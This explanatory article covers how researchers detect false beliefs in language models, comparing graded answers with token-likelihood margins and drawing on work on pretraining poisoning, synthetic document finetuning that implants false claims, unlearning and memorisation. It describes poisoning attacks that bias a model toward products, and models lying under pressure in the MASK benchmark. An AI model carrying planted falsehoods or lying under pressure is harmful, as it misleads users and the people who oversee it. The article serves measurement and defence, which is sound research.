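# Detecting false beliefs in language models: generated answers versus token-likelihood probes

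## What counts as a false belief in a language model

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. It assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next in a passage, and it writes by repeatedly choosing one and adding it to the passage. What a model can say about the world comes from its training text, much of which comes from the web and some of which is false. A model trained on enough false text may come to favour a false answer over the true one. Researchers call this tendency a false belief, without implying that the model is conscious. They measure it mainly by asking the model a question and grading its answer, or by supplying a true answer and a false one and computing the probability the model assigns to each.

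### How a model assigns probability to text

Both methods start from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but takes 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia).

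The model uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four possible continuations, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

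Once "all" joins the text, the model computes a fresh distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of the two-word string "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same rule holds for a string of any length: multiply together the probability of each token given everything before it. Long strings soon produce tiny numbers (twenty tokens at 0.1 each come to 0.00000000000000000001), so researchers take natural logarithms and add instead:

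$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and the *w*'s are the tokens of the string. For "all the", the sum is −0.82 + −0.26 = −1.08 nats. A log-probability is never above zero, and more probable strings have log-probabilities closer to zero. A string whose log-probability is one nat higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

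A researcher can compute this sum for any string without having the model generate it, including an answer the model would almost never produce. A likelihood probe does this with supplied answers.

The score measures how typical a string is of the language, so it should not be read as the model's estimate that a statement is true. As Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, training fits the model to the frequencies of text, and no term in the training objective refers to the world. A popular error can therefore have a high probability.

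### From probabilities to a written answer

A decoding method turns a model's probability distributions into an answer by picking tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. After "So long and thanks for", it picks "all" and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next distribution, and the process repeats until the most probable token is a special one that marks the end. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability and, once "Charles" has been added, does the same for "Darwin". With the same model and the same prompt, greedy decoding always produces the same string.

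Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. In the toy example, "all" comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. Each token drawn affects the probabilities of later tokens, so two runs that differ at one word can go on to produce quite different statements.

Before sampling a word, the program divides every logit by a number τ, the temperature, and then applies softmax. At τ = 1 the distribution doesn't change. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, while that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 0.1 "all" reaches 0.95, and as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High values flatten the distribution, so at τ = 10 the probabilities of the four words all lie between 0.23 and 0.27. The words keep the same ranking by probability at each of these temperatures.

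### How false statements get in

During training, a program runs real text through the model and, at each position, computes the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's weights to make that number smaller. Training on the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" therefore raises the probability of "Berlin" after those words, just as training on a true sentence raises the probability of "Paris". The effect can also extend to other wordings. Aboulalaâ notes that a model internally represents contexts with similar continuations in similar ways, so what it learns in one context carries over to others that never appeared in training.

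False text can enter during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses mostly text scraped from the web. Some of it is honest error, and some is planted. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the kind of claim a scraper might collect. Facebook posts from January 2020 reported that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists during that summer's bushfires. The police had actually said that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them on charges over deliberately lit fires. The arson story needs no trigger, unlike attacks in which planted text changes a model's behaviour only when a later prompt contains a particular cue.

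(A false claim can also reach a user with no training involved. In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. The trouble there was in the choice of source. A claim absorbed in training sits in the model's weights, whatever source the model consults later.)

Developers also keep finished models up to date by continuing pretraining on newer text, which gives researchers a convenient setting for experiments. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired well-established facts with plausible errors: Marseille for Paris as the capital of France, 1922 for 1918 as the end of the First World War, and 78 for 79 as the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, then continued training small models on mixtures in which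 the false version made up 10% to 100% of the statements. Tian and Rizoiu ran a similar experiment with "The capital of France is Berlin", and gave a control model the same training on the same amount of text, but with the true capital in the altered sentences. Without such a control, it is hard to separate the effect of the falsehood from that of the extra training.

The third route, synthetic document finetuning, is deliberate. Researchers who want to control what a model treats as fact, for safety work among other purposes, have a second model write many documents in which a chosen claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim holds, including background and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers) and specific documents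 of each type, writes them, and critiques and revises its drafts. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mixture as if it were more pretraining text. Without the ordinary pages, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions. One of the claims they use is that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

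A model can be trained on a bare sentence that states a wrong answer about Berlin, or on thousands of documents that state a false claim about hot ovens and also include reasons for it and its consequences. These two kinds of training could plausibly leave models in different states, and whether "belief" fits both depends on what the word means.

### What researchers mean by "belief"

The least demanding definition in use treats a belief as a preference between two competing answers. Churina and colleagues define a model's belief about the capital of France as its preference between "Paris" and "Marseille" after a given prompt. A likelihood probe measures this preference as the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, a difference called the margin. The margin varies by degree, so a belief can weaken without reversing. But the preference is relative to the rival answer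 the researcher chose, and a model can prefer one answer to another while being unlikely to write either. Tian and Rizoiu make this point about their own score, which compares two named capitals and does not give the probability that the model will generate the false one.

Other researchers start from what the model is disposed to assert. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest version of this approach and introduces a test of whether models lie under pressure. To show that a model has lied, the researchers must first establish what it believes. They define its belief as the answer it gives to factual questions when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They therefore ask each question neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflict, or the model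 does not know, they record "no belief". Applying this definition requires more than one generated answer.

In ordinary speech, though, to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half off a worksheet. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on 12 language models and found that most of them were much more likely to accept the sentence when the speaker was reading aloud. The same experiments suggest that the models do this by recalling a rule about the paradox rather than by working out what the speaker believes. Philosophers also dispute whether a model can assert anything.

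A model can pass tests for a false belief by role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a model whose system prompt told it to pretend to believe a false claim about honey going bad. The model scored 100% on all four of the question-based tests that earlier work had used to detect implanted beliefs, though nobody would say it had acquired the belief. MASK-style neutral questions keep such instructions out of the prompt, but they cannot by themselves distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has learned to recite it.

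A more demanding idea is that a belief should also guide inference and action. Philosophy has a related, long-standing view called dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. What one says when asked is only part of that set. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for an internal state of a model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use comes closest to the idea that a belief should guide inference and action. Slocum and colleagues test their implanted claims partly through tasks that never ask about the claim directly, such as writing the code for a smart oven. If the model treats 450 °F as the normal temperature for cakes, that number should appear in the program.

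Measuring belief in this sense requires many tasks and decisions. The most systematic attempt is Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 different responses to each case, including a probability, a decision and a response to a bet. Then they checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. When capable models were asked directly for a probability, their answers were also fairly good estimates of the hidden number, which is encouraging for anyone who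 relies on generated answers. However, these were uncertain judgements about new cases, and the results may not apply to a planted falsehood about a capital city.

### Why keep the word

Many of these researchers doubt that models believe things as people do, or decline to say whether they do. They keep the word "belief" because it helps them predict what models will do. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that one could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but would still reason about the animal's behaviour exactly as if the state were a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same pragmatic standard, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one lets us predict what it does.

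Hase and colleagues add that stricter definitions tend to exclude many sincere human beliefs, since people are inconsistent too. "Knowledge" would be a poor substitute for "belief" because, on the traditional account, only true beliefs can be knowledge. The word could not describe a model's learned belief that the capital of France is Berlin.

Under a pragmatic standard, a model can also have beliefs only to some degree. The small models of 2021 gave matching answers to paraphrases of the same question less than 70% of the time, and Hase and colleagues concluded that they had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested five years later look far more coherent. Even so, the Alignment Forum post is probably right to describe a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and training a model on something false may not change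 all of those tendencies together.

Suppose a model is trained on a few hundred sentences saying that Berlin is the capital of France, but still answers "Paris" when asked. It has no false belief about the capital if we judge it by what it asserts. But the probability of "Berlin" may have risen from negligible to just below that of "Paris", and the model may respond differently on tasks that depend on the capital without asking for it. The correct answer therefore leaves open whether the model has absorbed the falsehood.

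## Testing belief with greedy and sampled answers

The most direct way to find out whether a model has absorbed a falsehood is to ask it. The researcher writes a question, the model generates an answer, and a grader decides whether that answer matches the truth or the falsehood. The score is the share of answers that match the falsehood.

To test whether a model believes the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, researchers might ask it what temperature to set the oven to for a sponge cake. The model writes a few sentences, and if they recommend 450 °F, the answer counts as evidence of the false belief. The wording of a single question may favour one answer, so researchers write many questions for each claim and average the results. They also put the same questions to the model from before the training. That baseline can be well above zero, for reasons that depend on how they ask.

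### Four question formats

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out four formats for testing implanted facts. They generate the questions automatically from two descriptions, one of a world where the false claim is true and one of the real world. Slocum and colleagues later reused three of the formats.

| Format | What the model receives | What it has to do |
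|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, knowledge | A question and four options, one of them the false claim; the true answer may be missing | Pick an option |
| Multiple choice, distinguish | A question, with the true answer and the false one as options | Pick an option |
| Open question | The question alone | Answer in its own words |
| Choice after reasoning | Full descriptions of both versions | Reason about which is more likely to be true, then choose |

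The knowledge format is the easiest for a model to pass without any false belief. If the options for the cake question are 425, 450, 475 and 500 °F, a model that would otherwise answer 350 °F still has to pick one of them. Wang and colleagues found that untrained models scored above the 25% expected by chance, because the wording sometimes revealed the target option.

Putting the true answer among the options helps, but the baseline can still mislead. Some of the implanted claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. One such claim was that a Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan airport in December 2024, when it had crashed. The researchers had chosen newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and an untrained model often favored the uneventful false version as more plausible, so a high score on these claims doesn't measure the effect of the training.

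Open questions give the model no options to choose from, and they resemble what a user would type. In the strictest format, the model reasons before choosing an answer. Scores on this format fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

The formats can give conflicting results for the same model. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the cube law to solve an ordinary physics problem, but picked the square law when it was shown both versions and asked to reason about them. Each answer is evidence about what the model believes. The second format gives the model a strong hint by describing the true law, and most people who ask a physics question don't supply one. But a model working on a long task may come across evidence for the truth and reason about it, and the second format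 is closer to that situation.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether reasoning alone, with no hint, would lead to true answers in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers. They used open questions about six implanted facts, and either asked for up to 30 steps of thought or forced the model to reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to about 1,200. The rate of false answers barely changed. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes but still answered 450 °F. When it reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed it.

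All four formats share the weakness described earlier, that a prompt telling the model to pretend can produce a perfect score.

### Grading the answers

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but this can miss cases where a model picks the wrong letter and then gives the right answer in its explanation. Open answers are harder to grade. The simplest method, string match, searches the answer for a word from the false claim, such as "Berlin". It counts "The capital is Paris, not Berlin" as a false answer, and it misses false answers that are worded in unexpected ways.

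Word-overlap scores are more forgiving and can be badly wrong. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) compared several graders on models trained to forget facts about invented authors. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date in 1930, and the correct answer is a sentence naming Moshe Ben-David. A model that had never seen the facts replied with a sentence naming Amos Golan. That reply contains 10 of the correct answer's 13 words in the right order, and lacks only "named" and the name itself. For such questions the researchers preferred an entailment score, in which a second model checks whether a reader would infer the correct answer from the reply. They kept word overlap for questions answered by a keyword or two.

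People can also grade for meaning and judge unusual answers that a rule doesn't cover, but they would have a lot to read. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts and compared four versions of a model. At 40 questions per fact, that would make 3,840 answers for a single format.

A second language model, called the judge, receives the question, the answer and a description of each version of the claim, and decides which version the answer reflects. The descriptions make the judge less dependent on its own knowledge, which helps with events more recent than its training. The instructions are stricter for practical tasks such as writing code, where an answer that merely goes along with an assumption in the task doesn't count as evidence of belief.

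Reisizadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers to the author questions and got much the same pattern as with the entailment score. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both graders are models trained on text and could make the same mistakes.

Slocum and colleagues discard answers that their judge labels "ambiguous", which are those that are vague, could fit either the true or the false version of a fact, or contain invented details that fit neither. The scores that Wang and colleagues published leave out refusals. When they asked open questions about dated events, the models often declined to answer because they treated the event as too recent for them to know about. This happened about 20% of the time after finetuning and 50% of the time before it.

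Leaving unclassifiable answers out of the score can hide a change in how often a model gives false answers. Suppose that before training, a model gives classifiable answers to 50 out of 100 questions, and 30 of them are false. After training, it gives 80 classifiable answers, and 48 are false. The score is 60% both times, but a user who asks all 100 questions gets 48 false answers instead of 30. Reporting the shares of true, false and unclassifiable answers separately would reveal this change without extra work.

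Discarding ambiguous answers also makes partial effects harder to detect. If training has brought the two versions close together in probability, the model may well write an answer that mixes them, which the judge would then discard.

### What greedy decoding leaves out

Even a perfect grader can grade only the answer that the decoding method happened to produce. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding because it takes little compute and is repeatable.

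When an answer depends on a single token, greedy decoding shows which token is most probable but not by how much. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.55 and "Berlin" 0.45 will write "Paris" every time, as will a model that gives "Berlin" a probability of one in a million. But if "Berlin" rises from 0.45 to 0.51, the first model will write "Berlin" every time, and a test that records only the greedy answer will make a nearly even split look like a complete change in belief.

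With longer answers, the greedy answer may not even be the most probable one. Suppose an answer can open with token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has 0.4. After A there are many ways to go on, and the best of them has a probability of 0.3. After B, one continuation dominates, with 0.9. The two complete answers then have these probabilities:

$$P(\text{A and its best continuation}) = 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$$

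$$P(\text{B and its best continuation}) = 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

Greedy decoding chooses A because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, without accounting for the probabilities of later tokens. The answer it produces is half as probable as the one it rejects.

The difference between greedy and sampled answers matters most when an early token largely determines the rest of the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a model trained to forget an answer can give its first token, "1", too low a probability for greedy decoding to pick. Once sampling draws the "1", the model gives a much higher probability to the "3" and the "years" that complete the answer. Where reasoning rarely reverses an early conclusion, whole paragraphs could plausibly depend on an early choice in the same way.

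### How many samples it takes

Sampling can bring out the runner-up if the researcher draws enough answers. Say the model gives the false answer with probability *p* on each draw. The chance that it gives some other answer is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it does so *n* times running, in independent draws, is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing the false answer at least once is therefore

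$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At *p* = 0.01, that comes to 18% for 20 draws and 95% for 300.

| Draws | Chance of at least one false answer if *p* = 0.01 | The same if *p* = 0.1 | Highest *p* still plausible if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 45% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% | 1% |

The last column, found by solving the formula for *p*, gives the value at which a run with no false answers would have only a 5% chance. A researcher who asks 20 times and never sees the falsehood can't rule out that the model gives it about one time in seven. More samples help, but some correct answers that a model can recognise don't appear even in 1,000.

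Measuring a rate is harder than detecting that it isn't zero. At *p* = 0.001, 3,000 draws produce three false answers on average, but one run could easily produce one or five, which would put the estimate off by two thirds.

Sampling settings also affect how often a false answer appears. If a false answer has a probability of 0.4 and the true one 0.6 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the false answer's probability to 0.12. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit. With a limit of 0.2, if the most probable token has a probability above 0.2, it is the only one kept, and sampling at that step is the same as greedy decoding.

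Reisizadeh and colleagues found this pattern on their author questions. With the limit at 0.2, repeated sampling produced almost nothing new, even at a temperature of 1. With no limit, more forgotten answers appeared as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 0.2. Readers therefore need to know the settings behind any result based on 100 samples.

### Evidence from memorised text

The clearest evidence that greedy tests undercount comes from research on memorisation, which tests whether a model can reproduce passages of its training text. In the usual test, the researcher gives the model the first part of a passage, decodes greedily and counts a success if the output matches the rest exactly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with the probability that sampling would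 produce the rest of the passage, a method they call probabilistic extraction.

One of their examples works much like the choice between A and B. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it would produce the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output diverged from the passage. If it had picked the correct token, every later token of the passage would have been the model's first choice. Sampling produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time, but the model fails the greedy test.

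Sampling could also recover more than greedy decoding in a larger test, on 10,000 passages from a collection of emails from the company Enron. With the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the passages, while sampling could recover up to 9.04% given enough draws. With the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

Greedy tests can also overcount, because someone who asks only a few times may see less memorised text than the greedy rate suggests. Hayes and colleagues measured the share of passages that a user would have at least an even chance of getting within a given number of draws. With the smaller model, it took more than 17 draws for this share to approach the greedy rate.

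Choosing greedy or sampled answers can change which of two models has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, with greedy answers, but a lower rate with sampled answers at every number of draws.

To check whether a model will produce any passage given enough draws, the researchers ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that the model had not seen. With 500,000 draws, 0.3% of the unseen passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. Luck explains very little of the result, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens in an exact order by accident.

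Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. They took a 100-token window every ten characters through each book and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.5%.

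A yes-or-no test does not show differences like these: with Llama 3.1 70B, passages at 1% or more covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, those at 10% or more covered 75%, and those at 50% or more covered 43%.

To check the threshold, they ran the procedure on a novel published after the model's training data ended. No passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

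The book study also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection of books, but effectively all of *1984*. Similarly, a model could fully believe one false claim while its average score on a test of hundreds of claims stays near zero.

Exact matching misses passages that differ from the original by a word or a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B assigns a probability of 14.3% to a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, and 14.8% and 6.7% to two slightly altered versions, one of which is the greedy output. The three probabilities total almost 36%. Including such near matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages that count as memorised by OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

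Finding the near matches by sampling would take a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 draws per passage. They instead use beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at once (20 in their experiments). This takes about as much computation as 20 draws and gives a lower limit on the total probability.

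### Models trained to forget

Unlearning research comes closer to questions of fact. Developers sometimes train a model further to remove private or dangerous information, then test whether it still produces that information. A greedy test may suggest that it doesn't. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much came back under repeated sampling with a score called leak@k. This is the average highest grade among *k* sampled answers to a question, where each answer is graded between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it contains. To estimate it with less noise, they drew 200 answers per question and averaged the highest grade over all possible sets of *k*.

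They used three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and the model has to forget 20 of them. MUSE-News asks about BBC articles. WMDP asks about hazardous knowledge, and they used its 1,273 biology questions. These are some of the TOFU results for Llama 3.2 1B, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods.

| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 32 draws | 128 draws |
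|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

On MUSE-News, the NPO score rose from 0.23 with one sampled answer to 0.94 with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make a model forget.

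The last row of the table shows that this conclusion is too strong. The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, yet its score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622. It reaches the right answers by guessing, because a question about an author's field of study has a limited number of plausible answers and 128 draws will cover many of them. Only a score above the retrained model's is evidence that information survived. GradDiff and NPO do leave some information behind, since at 128 draws they score 0.21 and 0.12 above the retrained model. BLUR-NPO stays below the retrained model at every number of draws, so its rise from 0.109 to 0.552 is no evidence of leakage.

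MUSE-News has another example of this. One of its questions is which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669, and a model retrained without the source article gave it in at least one of 64 sampled answers.

Multiple choice makes guessing even easier. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries.

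NPO was 0.04 above the retrained model with one draw and 0.12 above it with 32 draws. Repeated sampling brought out surviving information that a single draw barely detected, but distinguishing this from luck required the retrained model as a control.

### How far this carries over to false beliefs

The studies of memorisation and unlearning deal with text that a model had memorised or facts that someone had tried to remove. None of them planted a falsehood and compared greedy with sampled answers, but their findings about decoding apply to any text. If training on false statements has made "Berlin" only slightly less likely than "Paris", greedy decoding will miss it for the same reason that it missed the 37th token of the Pythia passage.

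The size of the undercount probably depends on the length of the answer. With the smaller Pythia model, sampling could recover about seven times as many emails as greedy decoding, but a 50-token passage gives greedy decoding 50 chances to diverge from the original text, while a one-word answer gives it only one. For short factual answers, the model will usually write its most probable answer, and the main loss is probably that the second most probable answer stays hidden. Early wording could matter a good deal more for open questions with paragraph-long answers.

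The threshold doesn't carry over either. A probability of 0.1% for an exact passage of 50 tokens is strong evidence of memorisation, because an unseen passage would have a far lower probability. But "Berlin" is a single common word, and even a model with no false training may give it a small probability after "The capital of France is". One false answer in 1,000 draws therefore means little until the researcher has drawn as many answers, with the same settings, from a matched control. The unlearning study uses the retrained model as this control.

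Recording the worst of many answers makes sense when testing whether a model leaks somebody's credit card number, because one leak in 1,000 attempts is a failure. But a model that writes "Berlin" once and "Paris" 99 times has no false belief about the capital of France. The share of false answers is a better measure of belief, and using the worst answer would greatly exaggerate the effect of the false text. A rise in that share from 0.01% to 1%, with no such rise in the control, would still show that the false text had changed the model.

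Sampled answers are in one respect better suited to testing beliefs than to testing memorised passages. A false claim can take many forms, as the *Gatsby* passage did on a small scale, and a judge that grades for meaning counts them together without anyone having to list them.

The number of draws required limits sampling. To have a 95% chance of seeing a false answer whose probability is 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 draws per question, or 120,000 for a set of 40, and another 120,000 for the control. Hayes and colleagues avoided drawing their 500,000 samples by computing the probability of each passage in a single pass of the model over the text and then applying the formula.

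## Scoring true and false statements by token likelihood

Hayes and colleagues could compute probabilities instead of drawing samples because they already had the passage they were looking for. A researcher testing for a planted falsehood can do the same, because they know both the true answer and the false one before the test begins.

Suppose a model is given the words "The capital of Australia is" to continue. Before any training on false statements, it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.04. After training on statements that Sydney is the capital, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40. These numbers are illustrative, and every score below uses them.

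### One pass through the model

Scoring an answer is faster than generating one because the whole text already exists. The researcher joins the prompt and the answer into one string and runs the model over it once. At every position, the model computes a probability distribution over the next token, and the program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. Cooper and colleagues call this teacher-forced inference. Even if the model gives a different token a higher probability, the pass continues with the supplied one.

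Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". The full string then has seven tokens, five from the prompt and two from the answer. The pass also yields probabilities for the prompt tokens after the first, such as "capital" after "The", but these only measure how predictable the prompt is. The researcher therefore masks them, or leaves them out of the score, and multiplies the remaining probabilities, 0.92 for "Can" and 0.978 for "berra", to get 0.90.

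Churina and colleagues mask the prompt in this way and include every answer token in the score. Masking does not change the difference between two summed log-probabilities, because both answers follow the same prompt and its contribution cancels. It does matter when a score averages over tokens, because five prompt tokens would outweigh the two answer tokens.

If both answers are single tokens, one pass over the prompt is enough, because the distribution at its last position includes them both.

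### The margin

The basic score is the margin between the true answer *a*⁺ and the false answer *a*⁻:

$$m = L(a^{+}\mid x)-L(a^{-}\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *L* is an answer's summed log-probability.

| | Before false training | After false training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Greedy answer | Canberra | Canberra |
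| Log-probability of "Canberra" | −0.11 | −0.60 |
| Log-probability of "Sydney" | −3.22 | −0.92 |
| Margin, in nats | 3.11 | 0.32 |

The greedy answer stays the same, but the log-probability margin between Canberra and Sydney shrinks by nine tenths. The odds favouring Canberra fall from 22.5:1 to about 1.4:1. Sydney's log-probability rises by 2.30 nats while Canberra's drops by only 0.49, so a test that tracked only the true answer would have missed most of the change.

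Because the margin uses logarithms, it is sensitive to changes in small probabilities. Any tenfold rise in probability adds 2.30 nats, whether from 0.04 to 0.40 or from one in a million to one in 100,000. This helps researchers catch a falsehood early, but a large change in the margin can have no practical effect on what the model writes.

Churina and colleagues count a positive margin as correct and a negative one as poisoned. Their main trends held when they allowed some tolerance for margins very close to zero. But judged by sign alone, the model in the table is "correct" both times. Reporting only the sign loses most of the information that log-probabilities add to a greedy test, so studies should also report the size of the margin.

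For their analyses of individual layers, the same researchers compare only the first token of each answer. They use logits, which gives the same result as log-probabilities because both tokens share the softmax denominator:

$$\log P(\text{Canberra}\mid x)-\log P(\text{Sydney}\mid x)=z_{\text{Canberra}}-z_{\text{Sydney}}$$

where *z* is a token's logit and each name is one token. Most of their answers were single tokens, and for the few longer ones the first token and the full answer gave consistent preferences. The shortcut would be useless for New York against New Orleans if both answers begin with the token "New".

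### Averages, shares and rankings

Every extra token makes a summed log-probability lower, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The per-token mean tries to offset this by dividing by |*a*|, the number of tokens in the answer:

$$\bar L(a\mid x)=\frac{L(a\mid x)}{|a|}$$

If "Canberra" takes two tokens and "Sydney" one, Canberra's mean log-likelihood per token is −0.05 before the false training and −0.30 after it, while Sydney's mean is the same as its sum. The difference between the means is 3.17 nats before training and 0.62 after. The later difference is almost twice the summed margin of 0.32 for the same model. Readers therefore can't compare margins in nats across studies without knowing which score each study used, and neither score fully solves the problem of length.

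The two-candidate preference converts the difference into a share between 0 and 1. Tian and Rizoiu compute it from per-token means, but when each answer is a single token it is just a logistic function of the margin:

$$r=\frac{e^{\bar L(a^-\mid x)}}{e^{\bar L(a^+\mid x)}+e^{\bar L(a^-\mid x)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

For Sydney, this share is 0.04/0.94, or 4%, before the false training and 0.40/0.95, or 42%, after it. A share is easier to read than a number of nats, and a few facts with huge margins can't dominate an average of shares. But the share changes little when the margin is large in either direction. If a margin falls from 9 nats to 5, the false answer's share rises only from 0.01% to 0.7%. The share also doesn't reflect the total probability of the two answers, so it would still be 42% for a model that gave Canberra only 0.0055 and Sydney 0.0040.

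A single rival may be a poor test of whether the model favours the truth. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact over many pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For a question *q*, the score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer comes out ahead:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf 1\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

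Ω is the set of pairs, *S* can be any scoring method, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The correct answers include paraphrases, so "NYC" and "New York City" both count as correct locations for the Empire State Building. *K* is a broader test than a single margin, but it is less sensitive. For example, Canberra outranks Sydney and every other city both before and after the false training, so *K* stays at 1.

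### Scoring whole sentences

Some falsehoods are about how two things compare, and expressing them takes a whole statement rather than a single word. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data that included dialogues in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products, and half were factual, with the assistant always favouring the wrong side. To test a model, they gave it a question it had not seen in training and compared the probabilities of two complete replies, for example one saying that HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson and one saying the reverse. They counted the attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the reply that favoured the same side as the training dialogues.

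The score is a margin between sentences *s*⁺ and *s*⁻:

$$m_s=\log P(s^{+}\mid x)-\log P(s^{-}\mid x)$$

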